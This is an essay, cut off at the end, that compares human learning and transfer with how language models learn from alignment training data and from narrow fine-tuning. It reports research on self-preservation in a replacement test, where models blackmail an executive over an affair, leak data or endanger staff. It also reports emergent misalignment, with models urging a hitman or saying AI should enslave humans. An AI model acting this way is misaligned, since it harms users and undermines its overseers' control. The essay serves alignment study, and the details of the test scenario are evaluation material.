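Someone can also do well on a test by following rules that are wrong. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a 12-year-old whose teacher regarded him as one of her best mathematics pupils. He was making much better than average progress through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI). Pupils in such programmes worked alone through cards or booklets and took tests to find out whether they could move on (Penn State World Campus).

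Erlwanger interviewed Benny and found that he had invented many of his own rules. Benny wrote 2/10 as 1.2 because 2 and 10 make 12, and 4/11 as 1.5 because 4 and 11 make 15. He thought 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07 because each number has one digit after the decimal point, so the answer should have two. This rule works for multiplication, where 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12, so some of his answers were right. The tests checked only his answers, so they did not reveal how he had reached them.

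Language models can also learn a wrong rule from good examples. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on chats in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples fitted the rule "always ask" just as well as the intended rule.

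Bethany Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Martha Alibali found in 2001 that understanding a concept and practising a procedure can each help the other, although Benny's case could suggest that understanding should come first. They taught fifth- and sixth-grade pupils to place decimals on a number line. Children who started with a better understanding of decimals improved more at the task, and those who improved more also gained more understanding. Much of this evidence is correlational, so abler or keener children might have improved at both. In a second experiment, however, the researchers helped children picture the problem correctly, for example by dividing the line into tenths, and this improved their skill.

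What people learn from a lesson also depends on what they try to do with it. In *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer* (Needham and Begg, 1991), some people tried to solve a problem before hearing the solution, while others studied the same text to remember it. Those who had tried to solve the problem were more likely to use its solution later on a different problem, without a hint. Those who had studied to remember the text recalled it better. Training a model to predict an explanation word by word might be closer to studying for memory, though the model may also have to work out some of an argument to predict how it ends.

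### Memorising facts with a meaningless word

Rote learning can still be a useful first step. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained language models on invented facts in which a meaningless symbol replaced the relation between two names. For example, a model might learn "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X stands for "has as mother" but the data doesn't include that meaning. There were five relations, each with its own symbol and 100 facts.

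After 20 passes through the facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could complete them when given the symbol, but it answered only 36% of ordinary questions correctly. One pass of fine-tuning on half of the facts, using a single normal wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", then raised its accuracy to 76% on facts and wordings left out of this second stage.

More memorising in the first stage made the second stage work better. These are the results for facts about authors:

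| Passes in the first stage | Correct with the symbol | Correct with new wordings after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The model had already memorized every fact after six passes, yet four more passes improved its later answers. A model trained for 20 passes in the first stage answered 76% of the reworded questions correctly even when the second stage used only one fact, repeated eight times.

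This works because the second stage only has to teach the model that the answer to a question about someone's mother is the name that follows X. It doesn't have to teach each fact again. The benefit carried over to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. With ten wordings, both this method and ordinary fine-tuning reached about 90%, but ordinary fine-tuning needed roughly twice as many training tokens.

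However, the names of invented people's mothers are arbitrary, so there was nothing to understand beyond the meaning of the relation. Rewording a question is an easy kind of transfer, but when Wu and colleagues asked for the child instead of the mother, accuracy rose from 0 to only 26%. Similarly, memorising the order of eight cards would not teach someone to arrange ten.

In another experiment, a model memorised pairs of mothers and children. A little further training then gave these pairs a harmful meaning, so that the model named the child when asked whom the mother was abusing. The meaning of what a model has memorised can depend on a small amount of later training. The same might be true of documents about how a model behaves.

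### A test in which a model may be replaced

Much of the research on teaching models reasons uses the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of fictional situations in which a model can protect itself or its goals by doing something harmful. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a model handling a company's email learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action.

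In one scenario from *Teaching Claude Why*, the model has instructions to serve American interests, and a man is about to shut it down. Emails in the scenario reveal that he is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they had to use the affair against him because a shutdown would end their ability to serve American interests.

The test is useful because, unlike most training, it requires the model to read many messages, use tools, discover the opportunity for itself and accept its own replacement if it behaves well. But the test has become well known, and a model that has read about it may recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using Claude models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios.

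### Good actions with and without reasons

In their first attempt to reduce misalignment, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the test. They kept only responses in which the assistant behaved well and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts. This reduced the average misalignment rate on three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

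The researchers then generated the responses with extra instructions in Claude's prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, as in context distillation. The assistant in the new examples still refused to do harm, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. In one example, it refused to falsify performance data, and also planned to say openly that the measure was unfair and to look for a proper way to challenge it. Training on these responses reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

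The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which users, not the assistant, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. In many cases, the user could resolve it by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. For example, a security specialist at an electricity network asked whether automatic defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude discussed an earlier accident, suggested different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and explained why it should not choose the number itself.

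| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice also led to better behaviour than either set of dilemmas did on a broader set of alignment tests. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise the three scenarios.

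Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on very well-behaved responses that followed an instruction to be ruthless. This lowered the misalignment rate further. The instruction made good behaviour less likely, so the model's parameters presumably had to change more to produce it. This fits the earlier finding that a model learns less when its prompt already makes the right answer likely.

The advice's effect depended on how Claude wrote it as well as on its being about ethics. Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. When the researchers left out this final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved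 the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

The final rewrite may have given the answers better reasons, but it could also have made them more careful, more consistent or better as advice. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. A useful comparison would be to rewrite the answers just as carefully but allow only recommendations.

### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. They expected documents to teach the constitution better than chats would, because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining. A chat in which the assistant states new facts about itself might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. The document-trained models did remember the constitution better than models trained on the same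 information in question-and-answer form.

The researchers combined these documents with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A story can describe a character's thoughts, so it can show why the character acts as well as what the character does. Some of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and emphasised what the researchers call good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm. The combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

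This result is not directly comparable with the fall from 22% to about 1% after training on advice, because the 65% is for blackmail alone. The documents appear to have reduced blackmail by a smaller proportion, but these models had no direct training in how an assistant should behave, apart from a small set of general chats.

Some evidence suggests that the models did more than memorise the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and were less likely to blackmail anyone. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and a larger set of documents could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other.

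The improvement also lasted when Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning intended to make it harmless. The versions that had trained on constitutional documents behaved better at the start and kept their advantage. But the researchers do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

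### The same cheese and two sets of reasons

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether stated reasons affect what a model learns from examples. They used model spec midtraining, in which the model trains on the documents before the demonstrations.

The simplest experiment used chats in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese, for example that it liked cream cheese better than Brie. One model first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both then trained on the same chats. The first model came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers about politics and culture.

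A preference for cream cheese is like 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in Benny's case, because more than one rule leads to it. The documents seemed to tell the model which rule to take from the examples. But documents that praise American things could also make a model more pro-American directly, without changing what it learned from the chats. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* separates the two effects by calculating

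T(documents + chats) − T(chats) − T(documents) + T(neither),

where T is how often a model shows the value in question. Suppose that a model shows it 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 30% with the chats alone and 50% with the documents alone. If the two effects simply add up, the model with both will show it 60% of the time, and the result is zero. If it does so 75% of the time, the result is 15 points, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the chats.

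The researchers repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could with six models and both sets of documents. Of the 12 results, six were clearly above zero, one was slightly above, and five could have been due to chance. For the model family that Li and colleagues had used, the result was 16 points for American values. For affordability, it was about −4, which was not clearly different from zero. The reasons can affect what a model learns from examples, but the effect in this experiment was usually small and sometimes absent.

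### Documents before demonstrations

Li and colleagues found a larger benefit on the agentic misalignment evaluation. They wrote a specification that explained, for example, how a fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should not assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each demonstration was a single question and answer, very unlike the email test.

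| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped the older model, Qwen2.5, far more than the newer one, Qwen3. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports new measurements of models that Li and colleagues released. When the demonstrations included written reasoning, adding documents reduced Qwen2.5's rate from 48% to 3% and Qwen3's from 14% to 11%.

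Documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Without documents, Qwen2.5 required about 40 times as many demonstrations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 required about 60 times as many when the demonstrations lacked written reasoning and 10 times as many when they included it. With the largest numbers of demonstrations, up to 80,000, Qwen3 did about as well without documents if the demonstrations included written reasoning. Misalignment rates were then near zero with both methods, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

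This result shows that a developer may not need to put reasons in separate documents if the demonstrations contain enough of them. Reasons may still be necessary, since demonstrations with written reasoning also give them.

### Explanations compared with more rules

A list of rules can't cover every case, but a model that knows why a rule exists might be able to work out what to do in a case the list leaves out. Li and colleagues compared explaining the reasons for rules with writing more rules. They expanded five rules into two versions of about equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed subrules. They then trained models on equal amounts of data for each version.

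Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the five bare rules. The researchers also looked at how often models twisted a safety rule into a justification for doing harm:

| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations had a clear advantage here on Qwen2.5, but the difference was small on Qwen3 because it rarely misused the rules. A model that has learned the purpose of a rule may be less likely to interpret the rule in a way that defeats that purpose, just as a boy who knows about refraction would not aim further off in shallower water.

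But explanations also provide information about how to apply a rule. A model told that it must accept replacement because people need to be able to correct its mistakes learns something about updates, audits and retraining as well. Explanations could therefore work partly by acting as subrules. This is more plausible because ordinary subrules helped too.

### Better answers, wider coverage and nicer characters

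Several explanations of these results don't require a model to understand anything the way Katona's successful card players did. One is data quality. One sign of this is the 19% in Anthropic's experiment without a final rewrite. Google DeepMind's researchers also thought critique and rewriting was the most important stage to get right. They suggest using the best and most expensive model there, and say that rewriting even a bad response can give a better result than a single attempt by the same model.

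More varied training data can also help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complicated standing instructions to ordinary safety training, in which users make harmful requests. The tools were useless for these requests and the examples contained no new moral reasons, but the model still improved faster on the misalignment test. It may have learned that its usual standards also apply when it has tools.

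Documents and stories could also change how the model predicts an AI character will behave. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the test partly as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered misalignment. The researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough to have this effect.

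OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that good characters are what matters. OpenAI's researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a good action, and another on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a bad one. The documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative. Both models then learned to reason about mathematics and code.

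The documents had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions about similar stories. But in more realistic chats, the two models usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In one test of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better. On tests of agents, neither set made a consistent difference. OpenAI suggests that any documents about the subject might draw a model's attention to possible misbehaviour and make good behaviour easier to learn later.

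The blackmail test was an exception, since the model that had read about good AIs did better on it. The researchers deliberately left out later safety training, while Li and colleagues got their best results from documents followed by demonstrations, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But reading about good behaviour and the reasons for it was not enough for this model.

The simpler explanations could all be partly right. It may not matter much to a developer which of them made a model safer in the email test, but it matters more in a situation that no document or story resembles, where only an understanding of the reasons would help much.

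### Models that recite a rule and ignore it

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* gives the clearest evidence that a model can know and endorse a rule without following it. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks choose crews for trading ships. Some models trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who always follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with fewer past runs. Others trained on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

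The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 choices in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. When the two later favoured different crews, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter reduced that rate to 13%. The models could still state the charter's rules, and they said about as often as before that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

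As with the harmful reinterpretation of memorised facts, a few later examples changed how the model used what it had learned. This doesn't prove that the model had failed to understand the charter. An employee can understand a rule and still notice that everyone breaks it when money is at stake. The 164 examples were also the only ones that showed what to do when the two aims conflicted, so it was reasonable for a model to learn from them.

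A second experiment involved no conflict. The charter had seven rules for choosing between crews, all of which appeared in the documents but only five in the demonstrations. For the two rules missing from the demonstrations, training on the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two rules with general descriptions, so some of the benefit may come from the examples.

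Most of these rules, such as preferring the crew with more postponed runs, are arbitrary, and nobody could infer a missing one from the charter's purpose. The experiment therefore tests whether models apply rules they have read about, but it is only a weak test of whether they reason from principles. Li and colleagues' explanations might generalize better because they connect the rules to a purpose.

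Researchers have seen a similar gap in models they were training to be good assistants. Google DeepMind's early models could list the values they had read about before they reliably showed them in conversation. In later versions, training on documents improved behaviour on most tests, although the researchers found this much harder to achieve than with chats. The effects can also be short-lived. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage of training on documents about compassion for animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

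### A test for understanding

Judd's and Katona's experiments suggest testing a model's understanding of a rule by changing the task so that a model that knows the reason for the rule would act differently from one that knows only the rule. Asking the model to explain the rule is a poor test, because it may have memorised the explanation too. Checking how it behaves in familiar cases is no better, as Benny's test results showed.

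The company that wants its model to admit mistakes could do this with the method of the cheese experiment. It could train two models on the same rule, to report every table they delete, and on the same demonstrations. Documents for the first model would explain that colleagues need to know when data they rely on has changed. Documents for the second would explain that the law requires a record of every deletion. The reasons lead to different reports in two situations that neither the documents nor the demonstrations mention:

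| What happened overnight | Colleagues rely on the data | The law requires a record |
|---|---|---|
| The model deleted an empty table that nobody used | No need to report | Report |
| The model wrongly rounded the figures in a table that colleagues use | Report | No need to report |

If both models report the empty table and leave out the rounding, they have learned the rule but not the reasons. If each model instead behaves as the reason it was taught implies, and both sets of documents are equally good and contain the same kinds of story, then better writing or nicer characters can't explain the difference.

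The company should also train two more models on the documents without the demonstrations, to see whether the reasons change what a model learns from examples or only what it tends to mention. It could give a fifth model equally well-written documents with a reason unrelated to the rule. If that model admits unfamiliar mistakes as often as the first, the company can focus on the quality and variety of the examples instead of which reason to teach.

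## How far training on one task spreads to others

The boys in Judd's experiment adjusted to a new target depth because they knew about refraction. When people only practise a task, they usually get better at that task and not much else. Fine-tuning on demonstrations looks like practice, and its effects are sometimes just as narrow, but they can also spread to unrelated tasks. For example, training a model to write bad code can change how it answers questions about marriage.

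### Identical elements and shared rules

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the common belief that practising one mental task strengthens the mind for others. Their subjects practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they improved. According to Thorndike's later summary, they improved only 44% as much on other shapes of the same size. Practice with lines of up to an inch and a half did not help with lines of 6 to 12 inches. Thorndike concluded that practice transfers only to the extent that two tasks have identical elements.

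This theory is hard to test without a way to count elements. In 1989 Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed counting production rules, the condition-and-action rules in Anderson's theory of skill. If a new task needs 40 rules and a person has already learned 30 of them, the earlier learning should be worth about three-quarters as much as practising the new task itself. Researchers can compare this prediction with the time people save:

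transfer = (T_beginner − T_transfer) / (T_beginner − T_practised)

Suppose a beginner takes 120 seconds to make a correction in a text editor, and 40 seconds after several days of practice. If someone who has practised only a different editor takes 60 seconds, their practice has saved 60 of the 80 seconds that practice on this editor saves, so the transfer is 75%.

Singley and Anderson found almost complete transfer between two text editors that worked one line at a time, although their commands had different names. They found less transfer to a full-screen editor, which shared fewer rules with the line editors. But later researchers found more transfer between understanding and writing code than the shared rules predicted, probably because people also use facts they learned in the first task.

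### Why people miss a useful analogy

People can also fail to use something they know. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of people think of this without help.

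In one experiment, students first memorised three stories, including one about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. When the researchers suggested that one of the stories might help, 92% of the students solved the tumour problem. Without the hint, only 20% did. Most students could apply the story but did not think to use it without the hint. The story was in their declarative memory, so narrow transfer is not limited to procedural memory.

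### One planning problem in three formats

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can transfer a procedure between formats. Its word problems list the steps in a task, how long each takes and which must come before others. The model has to find the shortest time for the whole task if steps can run in parallel. For example, if it takes 30 minutes to prepare a salad, 10 to make the dressing and 5 to combine them, the answer is 35 minutes.

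In the graph version, the steps are numbered points with arrows between them, and the model has to find the longest path. In the code version, the model has to work out what a Python function that finds this path returns. All three versions have the same solution.

The researchers trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,364 problems in one format and tested them on 225 problems in each format. They tried three kinds of training on example answers, as well as reinforcement learning. The models improved a lot at the format they had practised, but training on graphs or code did not reliably help with worded problems. One graph-trained model added up the times for all the steps in planning a fishing trip and got 85 minutes, but the right answer is 80 because two of the five-minute steps can happen at the same time.

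In a similar experiment with physics and mathematics, a small Qwen model trained on physics problems written in code solved 59.5% of new problems in code but only 28% of new problems in words. When trained on worded physics problems instead, the same model solved 47.5% of the new worded ones.

Graph training did help when the model then practised on worded problems. These are the planning results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning:

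| Training | Worded problems solved |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on words | 53.8% |
| 80 steps on words | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on words | 78.2% |
| 40 steps on words, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |
| 40 steps on code, then 40 on words | 38.2% |
| Graphs and words mixed | 38.2% |

Starting with graphs was therefore more useful than spending the same time on extra worded problems. The benefit appeared only once the model had practised the new format, so a test straight after the graph training would have missed it. Singley and Anderson's measure allows for such a benefit because it is based on how much practice the earlier task saves.

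The order of training mattered, and the model also had to learn the first format well. Starting with code did not help, possibly because the model still solved only 33.8% of the code problems after 40 steps of training on them. Starting with graphs made almost no difference when the researchers trained the model on example answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

The shared-rules theory can explain much of this. A graph-trained model may have learned to compare paths but not to recognise a fishing trip as a graph, much as Gick and Holyoak's students did not notice that the tumour problem resembled the fortress problem. Lin and colleagues think that people, unlike models, can transfer a procedure after very little exposure. But they did not test people, and most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed a hint. It would be interesting to give the graph-trained model a similar hint by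 telling it that the steps form a graph.

### Insecure code and advice about a husband

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than shared rules would predict. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this in February 2025 and published a later account in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw, such as letting anyone change a copied file.

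On new coding requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of the researchers' questions on other subjects, while the original model gave none. It told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

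These rates come from eight selected questions. On a broader set of 48, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Even 6% is hard to explain with shared rules, since writing a flawed file-copying program and giving marriage advice have no obvious steps in common.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user now asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. Betley and colleagues suggest that the spread of misalignment depends on the intent the assistant seems to have.

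A simpler explanation may be that a prompt asking for insecure code leaves the model less to learn, as Tan and colleagues' instruction to speak Spanish did. If this is the whole explanation, a model trained with the prompt should also write insecure code less often when nobody asks for it than a model trained without the prompt. If intent matters in itself, the two models should answer other questions differently even when they have learned to write equally insecure code.

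### What kind of character would do this?

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment, developed in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that training changes the kind of character the model portrays. A model learns in pretraining to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Later training makes the assistant more like whichever character would have given the answers it is trained on.

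We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that a helpful assistant would insert an unrequested security flaw in 2% of its answers, and a malicious one in 40%. Each flawed answer is then 20 times as likely from the malicious character. If the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, three flawed answers raise them to

(1/1,000) × 20³ = 8 to 1.

If a teacher asks for the flaws, both characters might supply them 90% of the time, so the answers don't change the odds between the characters. By strengthening whatever makes the flawed answers more likely, training could have an effect similar to updating these odds, though it doesn't calculate them explicitly and usually takes far more than three examples.

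Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The OpenAI researchers divided the model's internal activity into about two million features, each tending to respond to a certain kind of text, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

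The same researchers found that training on bad advice about health, law or car repairs made models broadly misaligned, and so did reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. The reinforcement learning result is important because the training used no answers from a model told to be harmful, and such answers might carry other traces of that instruction. Some of the reasoning models trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

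Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features connected with the ordinary assistant. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), restoring one of these features brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models.

A model can adopt a character from training data that contains nothing harmful. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans discusses a model that his team trained on 90 innocuous facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

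### Newer evidence for personas

Several studies from 2026 support the persona explanation, though each leaves another explanation open. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on wrong advice with training on answers written in an evil character. Training on the evil character caused much more misalignment, and the models kept their general knowledge. But an evil character also gives more harmful answers than someone who is merely wrong, so the content of the answers may explain the difference.

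*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature led to misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant characters exist in a model before the harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. He used the difference in the model's internal activity to find a small set of directions for the speaker's character. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the character directions to the original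 model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model has already learned. However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The behaviour could hardly spread if the model had not learned it, so the experiment does not show that the directions are responsible only for the spread.

Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of asking for insecure code. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the ordinary insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. In the first training step, the ordinary version pushed the model slightly more towards misalignment than the educational version did, as the persona explanation predicts, but this difference did not show in the model's later answers.

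### Closeness to the training data

Misalignment from fine-tuning depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in a Python format. If fine-tuning made the model play one evil character everywhere, this resemblance should have little effect.

Before fine-tuning a model, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far its internal representation of each question was from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that average, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The relationship is probably weaker for single questions, because the researchers averaged their results over groups of up to 20 questions and reported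 the model layer that worked best. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict where misalignment will appear.

Li and colleagues then rewrote training data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code with the same content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This large effect of format is close to what Thorndike would have expected.

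They also removed a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment fell from 4.5% to 1.3% when the direction came from that model, but rose to 15.3% when it came from a model trained on insecure code. This is strong evidence against the idea that all harmful training strengthens a single evil character. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because different data could lead to different characters, and the model could portray them more strongly in familiar settings. But a theory that allows any number of characters is hard to disprove unless it predicts which one will appear. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) similarly criticizes the persona selection model for not predicting how coherent the new character will be.

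Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, can often predict how much a behaviour will spread without deciding whether it belongs to a character. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or flattery in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. The rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject),

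where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations. For unsafe medical advice and DIY questions, the slope β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers of the model and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α were −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 62% of the time with the first method and 49% with the second. Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved models along the same line.

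Flattery spread almost completely to new subjects: a model trained to flatter users who asked legal questions flattered users about as often when they asked about money or sport. This study and Lin and colleagues' both used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which transferred flattery between subjects but failed to transfer a planning method from a graph to a sentence. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that how far training spreads depends heavily on what the model is learning.

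### People who infer what they are like

The best human parallel to emergent misalignment may come from research on how people's actions change their view of themselves. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. With no earlier request, only 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving. When the earlier request involved a different cause or action, such as signing a petition, about 47% agreed. The effect spread beyond the original action but was strongest for similar ones, as with emergent misalignment.

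Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. The psychologist Daryl Bem later argued more generally that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, especially when nothing else explains it. He applied this to a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. According to Bem, the $20 explained why those students had praised the task, so they did not conclude that they had enjoyed it. Similarly, a teacher's request for insecure code could explain the code's flaws without implying anything about the assistant's character.

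The human evidence for this last point is uncertain. In a 2024 replication by 39 laboratories, people changed their attitudes after writing an essay against their own view. But emphasising that they were free to refuse made little difference, although it should have made an outside explanation for writing the essay less convincing.

Real people's characters may also be less consistent than those a model learns to portray. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Whether a child cheated in one situation only weakly predicted what the child did in another, though later analyses found more consistency when they averaged several tests. Villains in stories tend to be bad in many ways. If models learn about character partly from such stories, bad behaviour might spread further in a model than in a person. This is a guess,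 but it would explain why programmers who write careless code do not usually start behaving badly in other ways.

### What "procedural" gets wrong

The insecure-code model's training resembled practice in that the model learned from examples, without a description of the behaviour, and was sensitive to the format of the question. Calling the result procedural suggests that we can predict its spread from the steps two tasks share. That works fairly well for a planning method, but for a disposition we also need to ask what the examples imply about the assistant, because the same insecure code can come from malice or from helping a teacher.

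A model can also lose most of the broader disposition while keeping some of the skill. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on a small amount of good health advice. Broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar quick recovery in their own experiments, but it largely disappeared once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. Their original good answers had been much longer than the bad ones. This is a reason to check for such differences in other experiments, though it doesn't show that Wang and colleagues had the same problem.

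The company that wants its model to admit mistakes should therefore consider everything its demonstrations could teach, since each one shows an assistant making a mistake and then admitting it. The model might learn to be honest, but it might also learn to be careless or to apologise a lot. To reduce the risk of carelessness, the company could leave the mistakes out of the error measure, so that the model trains only on noticing and admitting them. It should then count both admissions and new mistakes in the overnight database task, and compare the results with those of a model trained on equally polite chats that contain no mistakes.

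## What a model does and what it can say about it

Asking a model whether it admits its mistakes would be much faster than counting its mistakes and admissions over many nights of database work. Psychologists also rely on people's reports when judging whether a memory is declarative or procedural. But what people and language models say about themselves can be a poor guide to what they know or do.

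### Running a sugar factory

In one well-known experiment, people run a simulated sugar factory and try to keep its output at 9,000 tons by choosing how many workers to employ. They don't see the equation that determines the output:

P_t = 2W_t − P_{t−1}

Here W_t is the number of workers in hundreds, P_t is the new output in thousands of tons, and P_{t−1} is the previous output. W and P both stay between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of the trials, the program also moves the output up or down by one step at random.

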